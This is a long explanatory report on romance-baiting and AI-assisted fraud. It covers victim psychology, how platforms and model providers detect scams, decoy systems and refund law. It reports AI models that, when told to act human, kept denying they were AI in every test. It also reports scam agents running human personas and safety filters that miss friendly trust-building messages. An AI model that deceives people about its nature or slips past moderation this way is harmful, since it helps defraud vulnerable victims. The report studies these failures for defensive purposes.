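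The survey measured depression in 2002, before the period its fraud questions covered, so the fraud could not have caused the depression. It measured satisfaction with social life only in 2008, after that period. Victims often feel ashamed and face ridicule from relatives, so fraud could have made some of them lonely. The depression result is stronger evidence, although poor health or money worries could have led to both the depression and the fraud.

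Loneliness may also matter less than a tendency to idealise romantic partners. Buchanan and Whitty (2014), in *The Online Dating Romance Scam*, found that people with this tendency were more likely to have been victims, but loneliness was not a clear predictor. Most people on a dating site want company, so loneliness would do little to distinguish victims from other users.

Most of the evidence on bereavement comes from individual cases, such as those of Simon and Alice Lin, who had both lost a spouse. Recently losing a spouse plausibly makes someone more susceptible, because they no longer have a companion who would have asked about a bank transfer. But reporters choose moving cases, and widowed people are also older and often wealthier than average, so these cases can't show how much grief itself adds to the risk.

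There is stronger evidence that cognitive decline is a cause. Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, asked 935 older people without dementia about their attitudes to callers and offers, then followed them for about six years. Each one-point step towards lower scam awareness was associated with a 56% higher rate of developing Alzheimer's dementia. The most likely explanation is that early disease was already impairing their judgment. The study didn't measure losses, so it links the disease to lower scam awareness but doesn't show that people with lower awareness are defrauded more often.

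It is less clear whether overconfidence makes people more vulnerable. In a 2023 British survey that SmarterArticles describes, 91% of people aged 18 to 24 were confident they could spot a fake request for personal information. Only 27% said they would always check whether an unexpected contact was trustworthy, compared with more than 60% of people over 55. Confidence may make young people careless, or they may receive too many unexpected messages to check them all. The survey also concerned impersonation scams, in which a quick check usually shows whether the contact is genuine.

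People who have been defrauded once are more likely than others to be defrauded again. Whatever made them susceptible the first time may still be there. Scammers also know that these people have paid before, as Simon's second scammer evidently did, so they approach them more often and know what to offer. The higher risk therefore doesn't mean that the first fraud weakened them.

In *Emotional arousal may increase susceptibility to fraud in older and younger adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people to tasks meant to make them excited, angry or calm, and showed everyone misleading advertisements. Among participants who responded to their task as intended, the excited and angry ones were more willing to buy than the calm ones. This suggests that excitement or anger makes people more susceptible, but doesn't prove it, because random assignment didn't determine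 who responded to the tasks, and people who are easily stirred may also be easier to sell to. Participants also only stated an intention to buy in a laboratory, without spending any money. Scammers can deliberately provoke such emotions by announcing a sudden profit or a sudden arrest.

### A woman who half knew

Jean Booth sent money to a man she half knew did not exist. Her case does not fit easily with most advice about scams, which assumes that victims lack information. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes the day she waited for her boyfriend, Donnie, to arrive at the airport. They had never met or even spoken on the phone, and part of her knew he would not come. When he wrote hours later that he couldn't get a plane ticket and was in danger, and asked her for money again, she pulled into a parking lot and cried.

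Jean already suspected most of what a fact sheet on romance scams would have told her, but her reasons for ignoring the suspicion outweighed her reasons for acting on it. Accepting that Donnie was fake meant losing him that evening, while another payment preserved the chance of a life with him if he was real. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that he is real might still send $500 if that life would be worth more than $5,000 to them.

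The psychologist Monica Whitty has compared the experience of romance scam victims to the near-wins that keep gamblers playing. With each request for money, the scammer promises that this is the last obstacle before the relationship becomes real. When the scammer claims to have missed a flight, the victim feels that they almost met. Victims also find it harder to stop once they have sent money, because stopping means accepting that the money is lost rather than invested in a future together.

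Jean may not be typical. In Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people who appear to be paying into romance-baiting scams. Of the 8,103 victims the FBI notified, 77% did not know they were being scammed, according to Retirement Scam Guide's *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*, so the warning gave most of them new information. The other 23% include people like Jean, but probably also people who had already recognized the scam and stopped paying.

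Victims can also reject the warnings they receive. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reviewed how banks handle romance fraud. *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* says prevention is difficult because victims can be "under the spell" of the fraudster. A bank clerk who warns a customer is a stranger contradicting someone the customer has talked to every day for months. One victim in the review lost more than £428,000.

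### What AI changes

AI mainly changes how scammers approach their targets, not how old, lonely or rich those targets are. It raises the susceptibility of people who would not have fallen for a clumsier approach.

Bad grammar is no longer a reliable warning sign, and this probably most affects people whose confidence comes from having caught badly written scams. They may even take fluent writing as a sign that the writer is genuine.

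AI agents can also exploit a victim's situation by giving constant attention. An agent can write at length to every widower who is awake and alone at three in the morning, which a worker with 100 conversations can't do. The volunteers who chatted with an AI for a week found it easy to confide in, but no trial has measured whether round-the-clock attention makes lonely people in particular more likely to send money.

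The best evidence about tailoring comes from phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) had AI search for public information about each of 101 participants and write an email to suit them. About 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For ordinary phishing emails, the share was 12%. Tailoring appears to work very well, and the AI did it without a human expert.

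Tailoring by AI may help less in a long scam, because scam workers already adopt the victim's interests and adjust the persona after a few days of conversation. AI would add most in the first message, before a worker has learned anything about the target. That could still matter a great deal, since scammers lose most targets at that stage.

### Recognising a machine

People are poor at telling a good language model from a person in a short written chat. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and decide which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

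Those participants knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it. A scam victim has neither advantage, and today's models are much better than GPT-4.5. Victims have more chances to notice a contradiction in a longer relationship, but they also have more reasons to forgive it.

Even recognizing every chatbot would protect people less than it seems. Workers in the compounds still do much of the talking, so a victim who correctly concludes that Emily is human still doesn't know whether she is honest. People may also wrongly suspect a shy, honest person who uses a chatbot to polish messages to someone they like. "Is this person asking me to move money?" is a more useful question than "Is this a machine?" and far easier to answer.

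### Whether training lasts

Warnings can work even on people who have fallen for fraud before. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues (2014) warned past victims about a scam, then had a former telemarketer call them with a mock scam two or four weeks later. Some had been warned about the same scam and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright. The warning about the same scam led to more flat refusals, but its effect faded with time, unlike that of the other warning.

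Longer-lasting effects seem to need repetition. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) found that short online lessons made people less susceptible for at least three months, in some cases only with a reminder. A romance-baiting scam also takes about three months, so if the scammer first writes two months after the lesson, its effect may have worn off before the scammer asks for anything.

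Results from workplaces are more discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. The failure rate was less than two percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. Many employees probably regarded the training as a chore. People who choose to read about romance scams may be more attentive, but they may also be the ones who least need the information.

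Training can also make people suspicious of honest messages. In *Who Falls for Phish?* (2010), Sheng, Holbrook and colleagues gave 1,001 people a role-playing exercise with real and fraudulent emails. Educational materials made participants 40% less likely to enter information on fraudulent pages, but some of the materials made them slightly less likely to click on legitimate links.

Training that makes people slightly less likely to answer honest messages can prevent many honest conversations, because most messages are honest. Suppose scammers send 20 of every 1,000 first messages on a dating site. If training cuts replies to scammers from 10% to 6% and replies to honest people from 50% to 45%, it prevents fewer than one reply to a scammer and 49 replies to honest people. That may be worthwhile when one reply to a scammer can lead to the loss of a pension. But for lonely people, the missed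 conversations are a loss, and may leave them lonelier and more likely to answer the next message that gets through.

Advice that applies only when money comes up avoids most of this drawback. Lloyds tells customers to talk to a friend or relative about the relationship before sending money, which leaves them free to reply to anyone. This advice also works whether the scammer is a human, an AI agent or a mixture of the two. Scammers know that such conversations can expose them, so they forbid them. The people who posed as Johnny Depp and took $175,000 from a woman in Michigan told her to keep the payments secret from her family. In affinity fraud, scammers don't need to demand secrecy, because the friend a victim asks might already have invested.

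## Detecting and interrupting scams on platforms

Scammers can tell a victim to keep the relationship secret from relatives, but they still need accounts and a messaging app, and some also use an AI model. The companies that provide these services can examine an account's connections, the content of a conversation or how a customer uses a model.

### Fake accounts and real friends

Graph-based Sybil detection looks for Sybil accounts, the many fake accounts that a single operator controls. It relies on the fact that the operator can easily link these accounts to one another, while links to real people are harder to get because a real person has to accept each one.

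The platform starts by giving some trust to accounts it knows are genuine. In each round, a program splits every account's trust equally among the accounts it is linked to. After several rounds, trust has spread widely among real people, who have many links to one another. Little has reached the fake accounts, because it can get to them only through their few links to real people. The program then divides each account's trust by its number of links, so that having many friends doesn't produce a high score, and the platform investigates the accounts with the lowest scores. The program has to stop after a limited number of rounds, because with more rounds fake accounts would eventually score as well as real ones.

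Suppose a network has 1,000 real accounts and 100 fake ones, each with 20 links, and trust has already spread evenly among the real accounts, giving them one unit each. If only ten links join the fake accounts to real people, half a unit of trust passes to the fake accounts in each round. After five rounds, the average fake account has about 0.025 units, and the average real account still has almost one. But if real people have accepted 400 requests from the fake accounts, four per fake account, the average fake account has about 0.65 units after five rounds and the average real account about 0.94. The platform would struggle to separate these fakes from ordinary people with few friends.

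An agent that chats pleasantly with strangers could probably get four requests accepted. Meta (2026) announced in March that it was testing warnings on suspicious Facebook friend requests. Warning signs include having few mutual friends with the user or listing a different country in the profile. Each refused request also keeps trust from reaching the fake account. However, once a few members of a group accept an account, it has mutual friends with the rest, so the first warning sign disappears.

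Many scammers don't have well-connected accounts. *Victim as a Service* used decoys to draw messages from scammers on Truth Social and Bluesky, and recorded details of 568 scammer accounts. The median account was 60 days old and followed 304 others but had only 18 followers. A platform could find many such accounts with simple checks on account age and follower counts. But a tenth of the accounts were more than two years old, and honest newcomers may also follow hundreds of people before many follow them back.

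Stolen accounts are a bigger problem for graph-based detection. According to CPO Magazine, scam accounts on WhatsApp are often real accounts that hackers have taken over, and the hackers use the owner's contact list to seem legitimate. A stolen account keeps its owner's friends, so it scores as well as it did before the theft. The platform has to notice a change in behaviour instead, such as a sudden message to all the owner's contacts. WhatsApp also tries to prevent some thefts by warning users when a request to link their account to another device looks suspicious.

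Graph-based detection does little against a lone agent with one account, or against a real victim who recruits her friends. It can also wrongly flag recent immigrants and older people who have just joined a network because, like fake accounts, they have few links to other users. Some of them are the isolated people scammers look for.

### Why friendly messages pass the filters

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers use to screen what people and chatbots write. They had a language model produce 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The conversations stopped before the extraction stage. For comparison, they also had the model produce tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

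| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance-baiting conversations, but for the wrong reasons. One filter classed an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers inspected the flagged conversations and found that every flag was a mistake of this kind, so they put the true detection rate at zero.

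OpenAI's filter still flagged romance-baiting conversations far more often than ordinary chats, but the difference could come from length. A filter has 300 chances to make a mistake in a conversation with 300 messages, and the ordinary chats may have been much shorter. If so, mistaken flags would be a less reliable clue to a scam than the difference suggests.

OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so their failure to flag any of the scams is weak evidence of how hard scams are to detect. Llama Guard's results are more informative, because it caught most of the scams that contained threats or suspicious payments and missed the friendly ones. Most of the trust-building stage consists of messages that would be harmless in almost any conversation, such as asking how someone slept, so a filter that judges messages one at a time has almost nothing to detect.

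Gressel and colleagues recommend following the whole conversation to spot signs such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. The conversations in *Victim as a Service* suggest when such signs appear. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63.4% of them, usually within the first couple of dozen messages. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts came up in only a few conversations, typically after 70 messages or more.

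The conversation has often moved to another app by the time money comes up. The dating site or social network has the first compliments and the request to switch apps, which honest people also make. The messaging app has the discussion of money but may have no record of how the two people met. A detector that needs the whole conversation would have to run on the user's phone or use data shared by both companies.

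### When most alarms are false

Because scams are rare, a detector that is right 99% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 chats is a scam, and the detector catches 95% of scams (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of honest chats (its specificity).

Suppose 100 of every million chats on a platform are scams, and a detector catches 95% of scams but also flags 1% of honest chats. In a million chats, it would catch 95 scams and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. For about half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 0.01% of honest chats.

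The platform can get a similar improvement with the same detector by checking only the chats where scams are more common. The table's second column assumes that 1 in 100 chats from unknown numbers is a scam.

| In a million chats | All chats | Chats from unknown numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 10,000 |
| Scams caught | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 49% |

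The drawback is that the detector misses every scam that comes from a known number, including messages from a friend's stolen account.

How a platform can reasonably respond to an alarm depends on how often alarms are correct. If it ran the detector on all chats and banned every flagged account, it would ban about 105 honest people for each scammer. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken ban, but people who see many false warnings may stop reading them.

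Interrupting conversations may not deter an operator whose agent is cheap to run. If a detector ended 95% of the agent's conversations before any payment, the operator would need 20 times as many to reach the same number of victims. At 30 cents per conversation, each uninterrupted one would still cost only $6. Losing accounts would hurt the operator more, since an identity for a new profile often costs $70 to $100. However, wrongly removing an honest person's account also does more harm than wrongly interrupting their conversation.

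### Warnings on encrypted messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company can't scan them on its servers. Its Scam Alert feature instead runs a small model on the user's phone. Meta (2026) published a technical overview of the feature in August 2026, during a limited test. The model looks for patterns that the company found in conversations users had reported as scams. If a message from someone outside the user's contacts resembles these patterns, the user sees a warning and can block the sender, report them or carry on. The sender doesn't see the warning.

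*WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams* (Williams, 2026) reports that in December WhatsApp began offering Scam Alert more widely in countries where many people speak English. The feature pauses a suspicious chat and shows where the sender appears to be writing from and which groups the two people share. Users have to turn it on, and more languages will follow in 2027. Scammers already have translation tools for languages with far fewer speakers, and people who speak those languages will have to wait longest for protection.

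Notebookcheck criticised checking only chats with unknown senders, arguing that the most dangerous scams come from people in the user's contacts. That may be an exaggeration, because romance-baiting scams usually start with a stranger. But a victim who saves the stranger's number would presumably lose the protection long before the scammer mentioned money. The limit is still reasonable, because checking every chat would produce many false alarms.

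A user can also mark a chat as trusted, which stops Scam Alert from flagging it again. This spares honest people repeated warnings, but it is a serious weakness against slow scams. A lonely person who dismisses a warning this way in the first week will not see another when the persona recommends an investment in the tenth. In *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, Google argues for warnings during a conversation because older protections focus on the time before it starts, while many scams turn dangerous partway through.

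To protect privacy, Meta receives only approximate totals of the warnings that phones displayed and of what users did next, which it plans to use to estimate how many warnings are wrong. But someone who has fallen for a persona will tell the app that they trust the sender, so that warning will be counted as a mistake. The feature could therefore look least accurate when users most need it. The model may also miss scams that victims don't recognise, because it was trained on scams that users recognised and reported.

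Meta publishes the model so that outside researchers can confirm that it looks only for scams. Scammers can also examine it, which is a drawback, but people would have less reason to accept software that reads their private messages if nobody outside the company could check it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that WhatsApp also displays a notice when someone outside a user's contacts adds them to a group. Users can leave without opening the chat, and the app silences the group's notifications in the meantime, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp Launches New Safety Tool, 6.8 Million Scam Centre Accounts Banned*. This could protect people from being drawn into a fake investment club, but it might not have helped the targets of OPCOPRO, who followed a link to the group themselves. On Messenger, Meta warns users when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious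 job offer, and offers to have an AI review the recent messages.

Some dating apps, including Tinder, ask users for a video selfie and compare it with their profile pictures, which makes it harder to build a persona from somebody else's photographs. The check can't detect a real person's intentions, and the studio behind GTG-15001 paid real people to show their faces. The studio also owned the apps, so it would have controlled any face check.

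### Removals are not results

According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta acted on, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts Meta missed.

Removal counts can also rise because investigators get better at finding scammers or because there are more scammers to find. The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook* reports that a joint operation with police in December 2025 led Meta to remove 59,000 accounts and pages, and that a second one a few months later led it to disable more than 150,000 accounts. Either reason could explain the increase, and neither count measures how much money people kept as a result. The 21 arrests in the second operation are more likely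 to have a lasting effect, because scammers can replace an account much faster than they can replace a manager.

In Ren and colleagues' simulation, removing suspicious accounts protected far more users than putting warning labels on those accounts. The simulated users were language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people. A better test would be to show warnings to a randomly chosen half of a platform's users and compare how much each half lost to scams.

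WhatsApp could run part of such a trial, since phones already assign themselves at random to different versions of the detection model. But totals of warnings and user actions don't include losses. To measure losses, the company would need to survey users or work with banks without undermining the privacy that makes the feature acceptable.

### What model providers can see

A company that runs a language model for its customers can see patterns across a customer's conversations that dating sites and victims can't. Any one of the conversations in the GTG-15001 case could have come from an ordinary companion app, but a single customer was running thousands of personas that claimed to be human. Checking a customer's overall activity instead of separate conversations also reduces false alarms, because few honest businesses run personas like these.

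Refusals are less dependable. Gressel and colleagues told three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to act as a human, then asked each one five questions challenging whether it was an AI, repeating each question 20 times. The models kept posing as human in all 300 attempts. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently, though those in the GTG-15001 case also posed as people in 2026.

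A firm rule that a model must admit to being an AI would have exposed the agent in the WhatsApp experiment when a participant asked. But it would also interfere with fiction and role-play, where the user knows they are talking to an AI and wants it to stay in character. The model therefore has to judge whether the person asking is sincere, often without knowing what the customer has told that person. Refusals work better later in a scam, when the agent has to ask for a bank transfer.

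Providers can also ban customers and share what they learn. OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet operation began with a tip from WhatsApp. Meta and OpenAI had earlier worked together against a Cambodian scam centre that ran cryptocurrency frauds, pyramid schemes and fake job offers, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools for WhatsApp and Messenger*. This cooperation makes sense because the messaging company can see which accounts contact strangers, and the model provider can see the personas and instructions behind those accounts.

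Model providers' safeguards don't stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) points out that these safeguards work only when someone trustworthy controls the model. Stricter rules at the large providers could therefore push scammers towards open models without reducing the number of scams.

Many people who use open models still rent them from a hosting company, because the largest ones need expensive hardware. *Victim as a Service* did so for its decoys. A hosting company can look for the same suspicious patterns as OpenAI or Anthropic and can close a customer's account. This leaves a smaller but important gap for models that scammers run on their own hardware, since Francis and colleagues found that moderately sized open models could already run a romance scam.

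### Decoys that talk to scammers

CHATTERBOX, the decoy system in *Victim as a Service*, uses a language model to play 37 potential victims with invented jobs, families and habits. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted these personas, and the system talked to 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted about eight days on average, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. The language model cost about $2 a day when the system was busiest.

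In about 17% of the conversations, the scammer revealed something that investigators might be able to trace, such as a web address, an email address or a payment account. The share was 37% among conversations that moved to WhatsApp. One payment account may collect money from many victims, so closing it could prevent more harm than distracting the scammer for a week. The researchers showed that the system works but did not measure whether it reduced fraud.

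Scammers often tested the decoys. They requested a selfie in a fifth of conversations, and some asked whether they were talking to a real person. One scammer appeared to be using a chatbot too, since they sent a decoy a request to improve the wording of a sentence.

The most obvious risk is that an innocent person could befriend a decoy. The researchers reduced this risk by never contacting anyone first and never reviving a conversation the other person had dropped. People approved the first ten interactions with each account and ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam. This oversight takes far more human time than the $2 a day would cover, and a cheaper system with fewer checks would be more likely to deceive honest users.

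Decoys could also hurt trafficked workers, who face threats of violence if they miss their quotas. A worker who spends a month on a decoy has less time to defraud real people, but may be in danger as a result. Decoys that quickly collect evidence and pass it on are easier to justify than ones designed mainly to waste time.

*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searched 98 Telegram groups for people selling illicit video chats and wrote to 53 sellers. Fifteen never replied, eight ended the conversation early and 30 continued it naturally. All 30 disclosed at least one way to pay them. About 42% of the payment details were inside images, which a text-only filter would miss.

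People who sell a service expect questions about payment, so these conversations were much easier than those in a romance-baiting scam. They typically lasted only three rounds. Because the system contacted people first, it may also have deceived some who intended to provide what they were selling. The researchers read every message before it was sent, which kept the study small.

### Using up a scammer's computing power

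Xing and colleagues propose making scam agents waste money. Their system, TokenTrap, gives a suspected agent a harmless task that leads it to keep checking and rewriting its own work. They measured this waste in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Depending on how the agent was organised, 50 rounds of such tasks used 568 to 2,487 times as many tokens as a single ordinary reply.

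Comparing 50 rounds with one reply makes TokenTrap's effect look much larger than it is. An agent simply asked to continue for 50 rounds used about as many tokens as with TokenTrap's most demanding version and over four times as many as with its least demanding one. Most of the token use came from prolonging the conversation, which any talkative decoy can do.

The cost is also small. The most demanding run used about 1.33 million tokens, which would cost an operator between $0.80 and $3.33 at the prices *Victim as a Service* lists for a much larger model. That run lasted more than an hour and a half, and an operator could avoid most of the cost by limiting the length of each conversation.

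The researchers also controlled both sides of the experiment. In the versions with several agents, they wrote the rules that kept the agents from ever agreeing on an answer. When they let the agents accept a reasonable result, token use fell by about 99%. A person chatting with a real scam agent could not set its internal rules, and the operator might become suspicious if a target suddenly asked about advanced mathematics. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that TokenTrap makes real scams less successful.

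### Protecting the decision to pay

In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) argues that defenders focus too much on detecting fakes. People are poor at recognising faked voices and videos, and a fake only has to seem plausible to someone under pressure for a few minutes. But every such fraud requires someone to approve a payment or hand over information, so Ashraf wants to protect that decision, whether or not anyone has noticed the fake.

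Scammers shorten the time a victim has to check the story. In the Hong Kong video call, the supposed executives presented the transfer as confidential, and interrupting a meeting to verify colleagues' identities would have seemed rude. Ashraf recommends waiting at least five minutes before acting on any request for a large payment, then contacting the person through a number saved earlier. A second person would also have to independently check and approve payments above a set amount.

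The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It applies its method for classifying incidents to one case, the Hong Kong fraud, and offers four hypotheses for others to examine. The first is that frauds moving between several channels leave victims less time to decide. The second is that scammers will increasingly fake the return call as more organisations require one. The third is that AI makes people more likely to comply in long scams, and the fourth is that criminals will tamper more with labels meant to prove that a picture or video is authentic.

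Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Ashraf says a meta-analysis found that people detect deepfakes only 55.5% of the time, but the reference is to a 2021 experiment. The paper also cites the 46% compliance rate from the WhatsApp experiment as proof of how well AI agents get people to comply, although complying meant only installing a harmless app.

Ashraf's advice fits a sudden request best. For example, one call to the real pastor would expose the cloned one. Romance-baiting scammers pressure the victim only after weeks of conversation, and a five-minute pause does little to weaken trust that has grown for three months. Calling back doesn't help either, because every number the victim has for the "Emily" persona leads to the scammers.

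A second person's approval is more promising, because the scammer hasn't spent months winning that person's trust. Alice Lin paid despite her bank's warnings, and the fraud began to unravel only when her daughter became involved. A payment service could let individual customers name a relative who must confirm any large transfer to a new recipient. The relative would need to have no stake in the investment, which is hard to arrange when a scheme has spread through a family or congregation.

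A check at the point of payment works whether a person or an agent wrote the messages, and doesn't require anyone to read them. It also raises far fewer false alarms than scanning every chat, because people rarely send large sums to someone new. But users wouldn't tolerate a check on every small payment, so it has to ignore those and misses the small thefts that automation makes newly profitable.

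When a payment does go through, the remaining defence is to freeze the money before criminals move it on. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents designed to speed up that work in South Korea, with advice from 37 police officers, investigators and analysts. One agent summarises a victim's emergency call and extracts details such as account numbers, so that police and banks can act without waiting for someone to read the whole transcript. Small models trained on police data did better than general commercial models on the system's tasks, but still struggled to summarise long emergency reports. The researchers tested the models on past cases, so the results don't show how much sooner a bank would freeze an account.

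## Legal duties on platforms and banks

A bank has to spend money on staff and software to freeze stolen money quickly, and it gets little in return if the customer bears the loss. Suppose a bank could prevent £1 million of scam losses a year by spending £300,000 on extra checks. If it owes its customers nothing, its only gain is fewer complaints. If it has to refund half of what they lose, the checks save it £500,000, which is more than they cost. Further checks that cost £700,000 and prevented another £1 million of losses would also save the bank only £500,000, so it would lose money on them, even though the bank and its customers together would be £300,000 better off.

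A social network has even less reason to act, because it can earn money from scammers who advertise. Scams drive away some users and honest advertisers, but the company does not bear the victims' losses.

### What Meta expected to earn

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. In November 2025 Reuters reported these figures from internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the story. The $16 billion includes advertising for illegal gambling and dubious health products, so it is not an estimate of trust-based fraud.

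Meta banned an advertiser only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to PPC Land. Below that threshold, it charged suspected scammers higher prices. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, banning them all would remove about 90 scammers and ten honest businesses. Charging them all more would keep every scammer whose profits covered the increase, and Meta would collect the extra money.

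Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with higher legal risk, according to Gulf Times' version of the Reuters story. At that rate, it would earn back the largest expected fine in less than eight weeks. The documents cited in the story also show that Meta planned to reduce its income from scams but worried that an abrupt cut would upset its business projections.

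Meta told Reuters that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% figure was a rough estimate that included many legitimate advertisements. That may be true, but the company did not give a corrected figure. It also said that users were reporting far fewer scam advertisements than before, which could mean either that there were fewer scams or that fewer people recognised them.

Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026 over its alleged tolerance of scam advertising (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). It was the first state to do so, though Santa Clara County in California had already filed a similar suit. Rhode Island wants the court to penalise Meta and restrict its advertising practices (EconoTimes, 2026, *Rhode Island Says Meta Ads Posing ‘Higher Legal Risk’ Generated $7 Billion*).

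The main obstacle to such suits is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects American platforms from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America, which has its own case against Meta, argued in July that the law does not give the company "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Rhode Island also alleges that Meta helped to create scam advertisements (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). If the state can prove this, Meta could lose its immunity for those advertisements, because Section 230 doesn't protect a platform for material it helped to develop.

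### Who pays, and when

The table compares what five legal systems offer a victim who sent the money willingly.

| | Who repays the victim | What platforms must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Banks, up to £85,000 per claim | Act against fraud on their services, but pay no refunds | Refunds in force since October 2024 |
| European Union | Banks, if the scammer posed as the victim's bank or the banks neglected their checks | Check financial advertisers and, in some cases, repay banks | Not yet law in early November 2026 |
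| Australia | Any regulated firm whose breach of duty contributed to the loss | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | Act passed in February 2025; duties start industry by industry |
| Singapore | Usually nobody | Obey government orders against scams | Shared responsibility rules in force since December 2024 |
| United States | Usually nobody | Very little under federal law | No general federal right to a refund |

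### British refunds

The British rules cover authorised push payment scams, in which someone deceives a customer into sending a payment. The bank that sent the money refunds the customer and recovers half from the bank that received it. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its customers. Unless the customer was vulnerable, banks can deduct £100 from each claim and can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly careless.

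In the first 18 months, banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days. But only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. The rest included civil disputes, such as complaints about a real builder's poor work.

The qualifying claims averaged about £1,200 (£316 million divided by 0.88, then by 301,500). The average romance scam reported to Lloyds was more than three times as large. The British results therefore come mostly from smaller and probably simpler frauds than those that ruined Simon.

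The refund duty also seems to have reduced fraud over Faster Payments, the main British system for bank transfers. *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an independent evaluation that Frontier Economics carried out for the Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Banks reimbursed 65% of the money in all claims, up from 54%. The regulator adds that the banks with the most fraud beforehand improved most, as they should if the cost of refunds motivates them. Some of those banks might have improved anyway, since an unusually bad year often precedes a better one.

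The evaluation put the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million after the extra costs to payment firms. It covers only the first year, and Frontier Economics warns that it can't draw conclusions about long-running scams. Victims of these scams, which include romance baiting, report them late.

Payment firms complain that they pay for crimes that begin elsewhere. Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) reports their view that the refund scheme does little to stop scams. The estimated fall in losses is evidence against that view, but the firms are right that platforms pay nothing towards refunds. Britain regulates platforms separately under the Online Safety Act, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about as much as it expected to earn from scams and banned goods in 2024.

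### The European compromise

The EU's new payment services regulation gives victims a much narrower right to a refund. A bank must repay a consumer in full if the scammer posed as that bank and the consumer reports the fraud to the police, unless the consumer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Lawmakers explain in the agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) that refunding every fraudulent payment would be very expensive and might make customers less vigilant.

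Other victims can get their money back if a bank neglected its duties:

- The sending bank must suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it doesn't, the customer bears no loss.
- The receiving bank must return money when the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible", and the customer again bears no loss if it fails to.
- The sending bank must refund a payment if it can't show that both banks monitored it for fraud.

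Banks must prove that they met these duties, which helps victims who have no access to bank records. Under the regulation, however, an unusual payment alone is not enough reason to suspect fraud. A bank might therefore let a widow's first large transfer to a stranger go through without breaching its duties.

Platforms can also be liable, but only in limited cases. A hosting service that knowingly leaves illegal content online must compensate a bank if that content leads to an unauthorised payment or to fraud in which someone impersonates the customer's bank. This duty doesn't cover ordinary fake investments, even if the bank has to refund the victim because it ignored signs of fraud. The law firm Freshfields notes that negotiators discussed broader liability rules but did not adopt them.

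The largest platforms must also ask advertisers of financial services for evidence that they are authorised, and make their best efforts to check it. This could have stopped some advertisements for fake investment clubs, but it would not have stopped the Date Bait operation, which advertised dates, or personas that start private conversations.

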